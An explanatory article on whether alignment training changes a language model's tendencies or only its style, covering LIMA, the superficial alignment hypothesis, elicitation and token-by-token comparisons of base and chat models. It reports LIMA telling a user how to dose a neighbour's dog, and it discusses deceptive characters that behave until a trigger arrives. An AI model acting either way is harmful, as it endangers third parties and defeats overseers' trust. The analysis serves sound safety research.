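# Does alignment training change a language model's dispositions or only its manner of speaking?

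## What a base model, an assistant persona, a register and a disposition are

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a base model, a neural network that has learned only to predict the next piece of a text. Its developers then train it further, mostly on conversations, until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. This further training is called post-training, and the part that aims to make the model helpful, honest and harmless is called alignment training. Researchers disagree about what alignment training changes. Some think the model learns a new way of speaking while its underlying tendencies stay the same. Others think the training also changes what the model tends to do, and that the new way of speaking is only the most visible part of the change.

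Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and to Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on it. The base model continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush," and then drifts to John McCain, an executive order on faith-based organizations, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. The chat model writes "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006," adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

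Both models name the right president. The base model's text reads like a fragment of a web page, and the chat model's reads like a reply to somebody. Even in this easy case, with nothing at stake, it is hard to say whether replying is a way of wording things or something the chat model now does.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Base models and assistants both generate text this way. In pre-training, developers feed the model existing text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce

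−Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it),

a sum that is small when the model gave high probability to the words that actually followed. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual diet at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. Nothing in the formula favours true sentences over false ones, or kind ones over cruel ones, except so far as the training text does.

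Much of that text has people in it, and predicting what they write or do next requires some representation of what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's assistant. The model completes a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, and David, who wants the same job, writes her a lukewarm one. A persona is a character that a model can produce in this way.

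A base model can take on the persona of a helpful assistant even before any post-training. Developers prompt it with a few transcripts in which an assistant answers well, then add the new question at the end. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 setup with fourteen sample conversations. Without such transcripts, a base model given an instruction mostly produces more questions or formatting tokens, according to *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*.

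Post-training makes the assistant the model's default persona. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. Lambert explains that the loss is the same as in pre-training, except that the prompt tokens don't count towards it. So fine-tuning trains the model directly on the assistant's replies, and any effect on what the model would write in the user's place is indirect.

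Preference training works from comparisons. A person, or these days often another AI model, sees two replies to one prompt and marks the better one. From many such pairs the developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each reply a score r, such that reply A beats reply B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1; a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to raise the average of

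r(reply) − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model).

The KL term measures how far the new model's token distribution, its probabilities for each possible next token, has moved from that of a reference model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The factor β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. If a model's distributions before and after training differ little at most tokens, this penalty is one reason. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, pursues the same objective by training on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

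A newer kind of reinforcement learning drops the reward model when a program can check the result, for example by comparing a final math answer with the correct one or by running tests on code.

The amount of post-training has grown considerably. Lambert gives about 10,000 supervised examples and 100,000 comparisons for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, and about a million of each for Tülu 3 in 2024. Post-training took about 5% of the total compute for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, and the share has been growing in frontier models. A 2023 finding that post-training changed little may therefore not hold for a model from 2026.

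An appendix to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints two answers to "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?", one from Tülu 3 70B after supervised fine-tuning alone and one after preference training as well. The first is four paragraphs of plain prose. The second contains similar information but is longer, with numbered points, bold headings, and lists of applications and challenges. This comparison fits well with the view that alignment training changes only a model's manner of speaking, but it could not have shown a change in the model's tendency to flatter, deceive, refuse or take risks, because a request for a factual explanation gives no occasion for any of these. The people who rank replies also consider more than layout. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, lists honesty and truthfulness among the usual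 criteria, along with helpfulness.

### The chat format

All of this training uses a fixed format. A chat template turns a conversation into a single string of tokens, with special markers where each turn begins and ends and a label for each speaker: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. The string stops just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. A chat model is therefore still continuing a document, in this case a transcript. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training as teaching the model to play one particular character. The assistant persona is that character, with the traits and preferences it shows by default.

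A model can stop acting as the assistant when the chat format is missing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without turn markers. The model continued the text as if it were part of a Jupyter notebook, a file type that mixes code and text, and produced several lines of notebook metadata rather than a poem.

The chat format also causes trouble when it is used with a base model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gave chat-formatted prompts to the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and got gibberish because the chat markers meant nothing to it. The experimenters then used a plain "Answer the following question" prompt for the base model and kept the chat template for the chat model. On questions about the model's own inner workings, the rate for the word "experience" was 15% in the base model and 35% in the chat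 model. The paper notes that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the different prompts. Every comparison of a base model with a chat model has to find a way around this problem.

### Capability, disposition and manner

Suppose someone shows an assistant a business plan they are clearly proud of, and the plan has a fatal flaw. Capability is whether the model can find the flaw, and disposition is whether it mentions the flaw, knowing how proud the person is. Manner is how it words the criticism, such as "this will run out of cash by March" or "you may want to take another look at the cash flow around March". Post-training could change any one of these without changing the others.

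Psychometricians who work on AI draw much the same line between capability and disposition, though they say "propensity" for the latter. A capability is what a system can do and a propensity is what it tends to do, in the informal version of Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, who have assembled tests for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power. The difference also has a mathematical form, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, worked out. More capability never hurts, so the chance of success on a task of difficulty b rises steadily with ability θ:

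P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where a sets how sharp the rise is. With a tendency there can be too much as well as too little. Success then needs θ to lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the curve becomes a hill, up to a scaling factor:

P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' simplest example is a preference for red over blue. A model must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. An experimenter can therefore measure the strength of the preference by varying the gap. The questions are so easy that ability hardly affects the answers, and there is no prose to judge. The researchers tried the method on six families of models, using prompts to strengthen or weaken each tendency. Estimates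 from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone.

A model's capabilities can affect measurements of its dispositions. A base model may fail a test because it cannot answer in the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A base model that cannot reply in the test's format may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. In the terms cognitive scientists take from Chomsky, it has competence without performance. So a higher score after post-training can be hard to interpret. Lambert reports that a second version of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, raised its benchmark average from 35 to 48 through new post-training alone. Lambert interprets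 most such gains as drawing out what the base model already had, at least where the post-training is light. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether further training can add new capabilities. In one experiment, models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pre-training data, but in another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain the skill from scratch.

Disposition is harder to separate from manner. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues count "stylistic preferences" among the propensities, and strictly they are right, since a habit of writing bulleted lists is a tendency. A usable test is whether an editor could remove the difference between two replies by rewording one of them, without changing what it tells the reader or what it does. If so, the difference is one of manner. Refusals, warnings and lies would remain after such an edit, so they are more than manner.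 Hedges are harder to classify, because "I think" sometimes conveys information and is sometimes only a verbal habit.

A register is, roughly, a way of using language that belongs to a kind of situation, such as writing a legal notice or chatting with friends. A speaker knows many registers and can switch between them without changing what they want or would do.

### Packed glass and annealed glass

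"Disposition" is an old term in philosophy, and the stock example is fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) attributes the simplest account of dispositions to Ryle, Goodman and Quine, among others: a thing has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. On this account, the glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it.

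Johnston and Bird found a counterexample. A fragile glass wrapped in foam does not break when struck, so the conditional is false, yet most people would say that the glass is as fragile as ever. The foam is a mask, meaning that it blocks the process that leads from the blow to the breaking but leaves the disposition in place. Masks differ from finks, which remove or supply the disposition at the moment of the test, like a device that cuts the power in a live wire whenever a hand comes near. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so masks are the closer parallel.

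Packing a glass in foam can keep it from breaking, and so can annealing, which changes the glass itself. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that dispositions come and go, and that glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. A packed glass and an annealed one may both survive the same knock, and someone who saw only the knock could not tell which was which.

Suppose a base model readily produces flattery and the chat model made from it does not. Alignment training may have changed the model's disposition to flatter or only suppressed its expression, and good behaviour in ordinary conversations is consistent with both. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that the same output can come from different internal organizations, and asks for evidence that a disposition holds up under perturbation, in unfamiliar conditions and when incentives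 change. For flattery, that would mean dropping the chat format, or steering the model (adding a chosen direction to its internal activations while it writes), and checking whether the flattery returns.

The analogy is imperfect because foam sits outside the glass, whereas post-training changes the same weights that produced the flattery. Philosophers dispute whether a mask can be internal to the thing it masks, but the idea at least makes sense for a neural network. The circuitry that produces the flattery could survive while newly trained circuitry keeps it from reaching the output. Even so, the flattery's return would not prove that it had been masked. If bringing it back takes a thousand new training examples, those examples may have taught it afresh. If it returns after a change of context, with the weights unchanged, that is better evidence of a mask.

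Philosophers disagree about whether a glass packed in foam is disposed to break when struck. The usual view is that it is, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen hold that it is disposed to break only when struck without the foam. The disagreement matters little for language models as long as the condition is stated every time. "This model flatters when the chat markers are missing" is a better claim than "This model flatters", and both sides could accept it. A system prompt that tells a model to be reckless is also part of the condition. It doesn't change the weights or whatever dispositions lie in them.

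### Two forms of the register thesis

The register thesis is the claim that the assistant persona is only a register and that the base model's dispositions remain unchanged. The best-known related view is the superficial alignment hypothesis of 2023, according to which alignment mostly teaches a model a format for dealing with users. Lambert thinks that hypothesis is wrong because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores across a range of reasoning tests. But this objection concerns capability, and a model could get much better at mathematics without any change in its dispositions.

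People who say "it's only a register" can mean two things. The strong claim is that post-training has changed only the model's wording. Given the same situation, and enough context to make clear that an assistant is replying, the base model and the chat model would make the same choices and phrase them differently. Refusals alone don't disprove this claim, since a base model may also refuse if the transcript in its context shows a careful assistant. The weak claim is that post-training has also changed the model's conduct, but only within the assistant context, so the old dispositions show when the chat format is removed.

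The strong form makes four predictions that experiments can check.

- Little training should be enough, because the base model has already met every common register and needs only a pointer to one of them. LIMA, an assistant that its makers trained on a thousand examples, is the test.
- The changes should fall on style words, such as greetings, hedges and transitions, and leave the words that carry content alone. Comparisons of base and chat models token by token look for this, with help from attempts to put a number on superficiality and from corpus linguists' counts of what marks assistant prose.
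- The effect should end where the assistant context ends, as a lawyer's phrasing ends at the office door. To test this, experimenters have a chat model write something other than the assistant's turn and check for the assistant's preferences there.
- Choices that involve no prose should stay the same. If all a model has to do is pick an option, there is nothing for a register to act on, and base and chat model should pick alike.

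The evidence from small training sets is weaker than it looks, because a thousand examples might be enough to change a disposition as well as a register. This could happen if pre-training has already supplied a character with that disposition and the examples only have to select it, which is roughly what the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues proposes. Counts of changed words have a similar weakness, because a single token can determine what the model does. Training might change only the first word of a reply from "Sure" to "No", and the rest of the reply would then follow naturally from that word.

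The other two predictions matter more. If the assistant's preferences appear in text that is not the assistant's, that is evidence against both forms, since both confine the change to the assistant context. If a chat model in its assistant role makes different choices from its base model when the context is matched and neither writes prose, the strong form is false, but the weak form could still be true.

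Neither form settles how closely manner and conduct are linked inside the network. Evidence on this comes from experiments that push a model along an internal direction for the assistant persona, experiments in which training on one narrow task changes conduct across tasks, and cases in which a model's tone doesn't match its actions.

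## LIMA: an assistant from a thousand examples

In early 2023 developers usually made chat assistants by fine-tuning on very large sets of examples and then applying reinforcement learning from human ratings. In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMa 65B base model on a thousand examples, using the ordinary supervised loss and no reinforcement learning. Newer models have long since replaced LIMA and its competitors, but people who think alignment training is superficial still tend to start from this experiment.

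### Choosing the examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted the questions to vary as much as possible and the answers to sound alike. They took 400 questions with answers from Stack Exchange, half on science and technology and half on subjects like cooking and travel. They added 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum for creative writing, and 50 items from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the last 200 examples themselves.

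The answers sound alike because the researchers filtered them heavily. A Stack Exchange answer had to be the top answer to its question, with a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters. The researchers excluded answers that were written in the first person or mentioned other answers. In the wikiHow articles, they changed the opening "This article" to "The following answer". In their own answers, they mostly acknowledged the question before answering it, because this had worked better in early trials. The whole set is about 750,000 tokens. They trained the model on each example several times, choosing the final version from between the fifth and tenth passes through the data.

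### What the raters preferred

The test set had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 from a second group of authors who had not written the training prompts. Zhou and colleagues admit in a footnote that the groups had been in close contact, so the test may resemble the training data more than it should. For each prompt, crowd workers saw LIMA's reply next to another model's and picked the better or called it a tie. LIMA's reply was equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. It also tended to beat Alpaca 65B, which the researchers had trained from the same base model on 52,000 examples.

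The 43% includes ties, so GPT-4 won outright in the other 57%. That is still a strong result for a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples.

In a side experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not change the helpfulness grades that ChatGPT gave the replies. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale, and training on varied questions led to better grades than training on wikiHow's uniform "how to" titles.

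The dialogue experiment is the study's best evidence that the base model already had the ability to hold a conversation. Each of the thousand training examples was a single exchange. In ten live conversations, LIMA could refer back to earlier turns, but in six of them it stopped following the user's prompts within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty examples are very few for teaching a model how conversations work, so it is much more plausible that the base model had learned this from the many conversations in its pre-training text. The new examples would then have taught it when to use what it knew.

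### The wording of the hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues called their explanation the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use in its replies to people. A base model is trained on text in many formats, such as forum posts, recipes, court rulings and source code, and the "subdistribution" is roughly those that suit a person asking for help. If the hypothesis is right, they added, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model "sufficiently".

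The hypothesis covers capabilities and formats, but dispositions, such as whether a model flatters people, deceives them or refuses their requests, are neither. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still think that alignment training changes what a model tends to do. To get from the hypothesis to the register thesis, one has to read it as saying that alignment teaches only formats, and then either count refusing as a format or assume that training doesn't change it.

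LIMA's training data included a little material on conduct. In 13 of the examples, the user asks for something more or less toxic or malicious, and the answer declines in full or in part and explains why. The researchers then tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its replies safe, but only 6 of the 10 replies to users with malicious intent. When one user wanted to break up a colleague's relationship, LIMA's reply called this unethical and advised against it. Another user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog and asked what would look natural. The reply recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

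Both replies are tidy assistant prose, so LIMA had learned the assistant's manner more reliably than its caution. This modestly supports the register thesis. Zhou and colleagues didn't run the same 30 prompts on the base model, or on a version of LIMA trained without the 13 refusals, so we can't tell how much of the 80% came from those examples.

A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, disputes the corollary on this ground. Base models can produce harmful or dishonest text because harmful and dishonest people wrote some of their training data. A small set of good answers can't rule out a deceptive character who behaves until some trigger arrives, because the answers fit that character as well as they fit an honest one. A commenter objected that the hypothesis was never about ensuring good behaviour. The post's author conceded that Zhou and colleagues had left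 "sufficiently" undefined and might be content with a model that responds safely 80% of the time. The commenter seems right about the wording, but on that reading LIMA's success gives no assurance that a model will behave well.

### Little training, large effect

A small amount of training can have a large effect, so the fact that a thousand examples are enough to train an assistant doesn't show that little changed in the model, though people often infer this. A shop assistant who is told "no refunds without a receipt" on the first morning will treat hundreds of customers differently because of that one sentence.

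A tiny change to a model's weights can also have a big effect on its behaviour. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, researchers froze nearly all of a model's weights and trained only a few, chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 weights could close as much as half of the gap in task performance between the base model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The experiment didn't measure dispositions.

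In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert concludes from LIMA that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat evaluations, but that the gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. He adds that this is why Meta wouldn't train its own chat models on LIMA's dataset alone.

The other weakness is the rating. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand worked solutions to grade-school math problems. On GSM8K, a standard test of such problems, the LIMA-trained copy got 14.7% right and the math-trained copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from the LIMA study, it rated the LIMA-trained copy's answer better on 84.4%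 of the problems and the math-trained copy's on 0.24%.

These figures imply that on at least 16% of the problems, GPT-4o preferred a wrong answer from the LIMA-trained copy to a right one from the math-trained copy. The math-trained copy wrote terse sub-questions and calculations, the format of its training data, while the LIMA-trained copy wrote like a chatbot, and GPT-4o evidently judged the answers by how they were written.

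GPT-4o's preference sometimes matched accuracy. On questions that take two steps of factual reasoning, the task-trained copy was more accurate, 36% to 21%, and GPT-4o preferred its answers, 57% to 20%. Human raters may also judge math answers differently from GPT-4o. In the LIMA study, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers about as often as they agreed with each other (78% against 82%), but those prompts were open-ended, and a person judging a math answer might well check the arithmetic.

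The length of the answers may matter too. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained models on the thousand examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. These models beat ones trained on LIMA's hand-picked set when GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 were the judges. Zhao and colleagues think that long answers contain more to learn from. The judges may also favor long answers, and their verdicts alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

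*LIMIT* (2023) found a gap between ratings and tests in the other direction. Models fine-tuned on small instruction sets matched models trained on the full sets on a battery of benchmarks, but did poorly when GPT-4 rated their replies. Mixing in LIMA's examples fixed the ratings and kept the benchmark scores, so here a small amount of training seems to have supplied mainly style. LIMA's 43% is therefore good evidence that a thousand examples can teach a model to write like an assistant, but weak evidence about whether the training changed anything else.

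### Format errors and reasoning errors

In their main experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues used tests with right answers instead of ratings. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters, on training sets of 100 to 10,000 or more examples, depending on the task. The tasks were math, two-step factual questions, programming and following precise instructions. They reasoned that if alignment only teaches format, the scores should level off after a few examples.

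The scores kept rising. They fitted a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. Under such a law every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. It can't go on forever, because no score exceeds 100%, but it held over the range they tried. The fit was tighter for math, programming and factual reasoning than for following instructions.

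To find out what was improving, they collected wrong answers from four versions of Llama 3 8B: the base model and versions trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. GPT-4o marked each wrong answer for formatting errors, reasoning errors or both, and marked math answers for arithmetic errors too. Training on 100 examples sharply reduced formatting errors, which then stayed about level with more examples. Reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set.

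Raghavendra and colleagues also report how closely each kind of error tracked the total. The r² for reasoning errors was 0.98 in math and 0.99 in the factual questions, compared with 0.93 and 0.83 for format errors. An r² of 1 would mean that the two numbers rise and fall in perfect proportion. These correlations are weak evidence because they come from four versions of one model, and the difference between 0.98 and 0.93 is very small. The shape of the curves is better evidence. It fits half of the hypothesis very well, since the model does learn a format from a handful of examples, but it also shows that the model keeps learning after that.

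They also tested new knowledge, with questions they wrote about 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. One asked for the father of the singer whose song had topped Spotify's streaming figures for 2023. Even with the relevant fact supplied in the prompt, the base model got only 34% of these two-step questions right. It got 48% after fine-tuning on LIMA's examples, and 71% after fine-tuning on reasoning examples from before the cutoff. Learning to answer questions at all could explain most of the rise from 34% to 48%, but the further rise to 71% is harder to explain by format.

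Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) defend the hypothesis in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They say its critics have refuted a claim about saturation, which they don't think the hypothesis needs to make. They restate the hypothesis as a claim about how short a program can be and still get a good score out of a base model. A program of about 150 kilobytes was enough to bring the base model Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K. They couldn't raise the score much with longer programs, and they accept that getting the last points may take far more information.

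Zhou and colleagues claimed only that a small set of examples could "sufficiently" tune a model, and never promised that a thousand would get the most out of it. But a hypothesis that allows any amount of further improvement is weaker than the one most readers took away from LIMA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who give the most careful defence of the superficial alignment hypothesis, call models "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety research. Their defence therefore makes no claim about alignment in the sense that matters for dispositions.

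### Eliciting or teaching

Raghavendra and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. Since then, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has become a large part of post-training. Even the open model Tülu 3, from 2024, was trained on about a thousand times as many supervised examples as LIMA. Researchers now mostly ask whether post-training elicits capabilities the base model already has or teaches new ones.

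Marks and colleagues illustrate elicitation with code. A base model has read good and bad code and can write either, but it often writes bad code because that is often the likelier continuation. Post-training that makes it write good code need not teach it anything about programming. In their view, how far this holds in general is very poorly understood. They cite two experiments. In one, by Guo and colleagues (2025), models struggled to learn the ciphers, as one would expect if post-training can only draw on what a model has already learned. The other, by Donoway and colleagues (2025), used chess puzzles and suggests that post-training can also teach.

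Both results can be right. Chess games are common on the web, so a model that can't solve a hard puzzle may still know how the pieces move, and training can build on that. With an unfamiliar cipher, training has much less to build on. If so, post-training can teach new skills, but most easily when they are close to ones the model already has, and in those cases it is hard to distinguish teaching a skill from eliciting it.

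A test score can't settle it, because a hidden capability and a missing one look the same before training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure instead how much information a model takes in from its training data. They go through the examples in order and record how badly the model predicts each answer just before it trains on it. The measure is

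EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final model's average loss on new examples).

If the model already has the capability, the loss drops to its final level almost at once and the sum stays small. Otherwise the model has to learn the skill, so the loss falls slowly and the sum grows large. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that learning a format also causes a quick early drop, separate from the slower gain in capability. This agrees with what Raghavendra and colleagues saw at 100 examples.

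*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough to produce a large part of a model's best performance. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Post-training therefore elicits existing abilities on some tasks and teaches new ones on others, and the measure can be used to find out which.

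For reinforcement learning, much of the evidence supports elicitation, at least when the training is short. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small math model, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The researchers gave the model from before the training 64 tries at each problem. It solved 23.5% of them on a single random try and all 29 within 64 tries. Some of those successes may have been lucky, since GSM8K answers are single numbers and faulty reasoning can still produce the right answer. Even so, the training seems mainly to have made good solutions more probable. After longer training, the researchers also found modest improvements in reasoning that this effect doesn't explain.

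Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces, so it should depend heavily on the base model. If a problem takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and only a correct final answer is rewarded, then about one attempt in a million gets a reward. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves more generally that when rewards depend only on outcomes, any post-training method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the base model.

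Worst cases needn't be typical, however. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work, cites studies that find the base model limits performance, but also one in which long training with periodic resets led models to strategies the base model lacked. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model in which a little supervised training on form alone was enough to teach the format, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger post-training will make models less like their base models, though they didn't notice their persona model's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew a lot.

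Lambert holds the elicitation view, but he does not think it implies that post-training is superficial. In the newsletter, he compares post-training to the adjustments Formula 1 teams make during a season. Teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, but they often gain more from these adjustments than from the change of chassis between years.

The conclusion is even less safe for dispositions. A model that solves a problem once in 64 tries has, in some sense, the capability to solve it, and training that makes it succeed every time only elicits that capability. But a disposition is a tendency, so it depends on how often the model does something. Suppose a base model, in the assistant's place, refuses to help with a poisoning in one try out of 64, and the chat model made from it refuses in all 64. The training taught no new capability, since the base model could already refuse, but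 the two models have opposite dispositions.

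## Comparing base and chat models token by token

Zhou and colleagues inferred from LIMA's small training set that alignment changes little. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They took three base models and their chat versions, and checked where each pair would write different words. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use the method. It also tests a prediction of the register thesis, that alignment training changes style words and leaves content words alone.

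### Ranking the chat model's words

The chat model first answers a question by greedy decoding, which means it always writes its most probable next token. At each position in the answer, the researchers then give the base model the question and everything the chat model has written so far, and look up how the base model ranks the chat model's next token. If that token ranks first, the position is unshifted. If it ranks second or third, the position is marginal, since the base model could easily have picked it too. If it ranks lower, the position is shifted.

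One test question was who created Superman. Llama 2's chat model began with "Thank you for asking!" and then named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book artists and writers". At the word "artists", the chat model gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model gave "writers" 58% and "artists" 13%. Because "artists" ranked third in the base model, this position is marginal, and the difference would matter little to most readers.

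Across 1,000 test instructions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. The other two pairs were Llama 2 with Vicuna, an outside group's chat model, and Mistral 7B with its official chat version. In all three pairs, between 5% and 8% of positions were shifted. The shifted tokens were mostly words like "Thank", "Hello", "However", "Here" (as in "Here are some") and "Remember", along with words used in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Tokens that stated facts were mostly unshifted. In an answer about the Chihuahua, these included the breed's name, weight and length.

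The differences also shrank as the answer went on. The KL divergence between the two models' token distributions fell, and the probability the base model gave the chat model's token rose, approaching 1 near the end. After about the fifth token, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mainly teaches a model the language style of AI assistants, while the knowledge comes from the base model. The evidence for the second claim is good, because a base model that can correctly finish an answer after "Thank you for asking! The" must already have had the facts.

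The comparison used different prompts for the two models, though. The chat model was given its official template with a set of safety instructions, and the base model was given a bare query-and-answer format. Some of the shift towards "cannot" and "sorry" may therefore come from the instructions rather than the training.

The 77.7% figure also lacks a clear baseline. Many tokens are pieces of words, and once a model has written "cart" in an answer about Superman, almost any other model will continue with "oon". *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough baseline by comparing a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, with a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, mostly on math problems. Their top choices agreed at roughly 70% to 80% of positions despite the differences in training and size. So agreement at around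 78% of positions doesn't show that two models are nearly the same.

Li and colleagues also found that the differences don't always shrink. The disagreement rate between the reasoning model and the small base model dropped to about 0.2 early in the answer, then climbed back to about 0.3 and stayed there. A small reasoning model from the same family disagreed with the large one much less, so size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Many of the disagreements were at the starts of sentences, on words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". A model that writes "wait" often goes on to check its work, so these words may be more than verbal habits.

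### A reversal that the count misses

In an invented example, a user asks for help getting into their partner's private messages. The base model starts its answer with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 30% of the time. Training changes these figures to 5% and 95% in the chat model. Given the same first token, the two models assign the same probabilities to everything that follows, giving instructions after "Sure" and declining after "Sorry".

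Suppose the chat model's greedy answer is a 40-token refusal beginning with "Sorry". The base model ranks "Sorry" second, so the first position is marginal, and the other 39 are unshifted. That makes 97.5% of positions unshifted, 2.5% marginal and none shifted, which is much closer agreement than Lin and colleagues found in any real pair of models. But when sampled, the base model helps the user 70% of the time and the chat model only 5%. With greedy decoding, the base model always helps and the chat model never does.

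The count misses the reversal because it uses the chat model's own text as the context. From the second position on, the base model is continuing an answer that already begins with "Sorry". Its predictions there are about how a refusal continues, so we can't use them to determine whether it would have refused.

Using the chat model's text is not a mistake in itself. The KL divergence between whole answers has a chain rule, which *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives in this form:

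KL(chat answers ‖ base answers) = E[ Σ KL(chat's next token ‖ base's next token, given the text so far) ].

The sum runs over the positions in an answer, and E is the average over answers that the chat model writes. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is a sum with one term for each token. Averaging over the chat model's answers turns each term into the KL divergence at one position.

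So the chat model's text is the right context, provided one adds up the divergences. In the invented example, the first position contributes

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.30) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.70) ≈ 0.96,

and every later position contributes zero. The whole answers differ by 0.96, exactly as much as the choice between "Sure" and "Sorry". If one averages over the 40 positions instead, the figure is 0.024, which looks negligible. A refusal ten times as long would bring the average down to 0.0024, although the user would be refused just as often. The share of unshifted positions has the same defect. It also ignores how far the probabilities have moved, as long as the base model still ranks the chat model's token first.

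The count of shifted positions can also overstate how much the meaning changed. If the chat model writes "However" where the base model would have written "But", the position may well count as shifted even though the meaning is the same.

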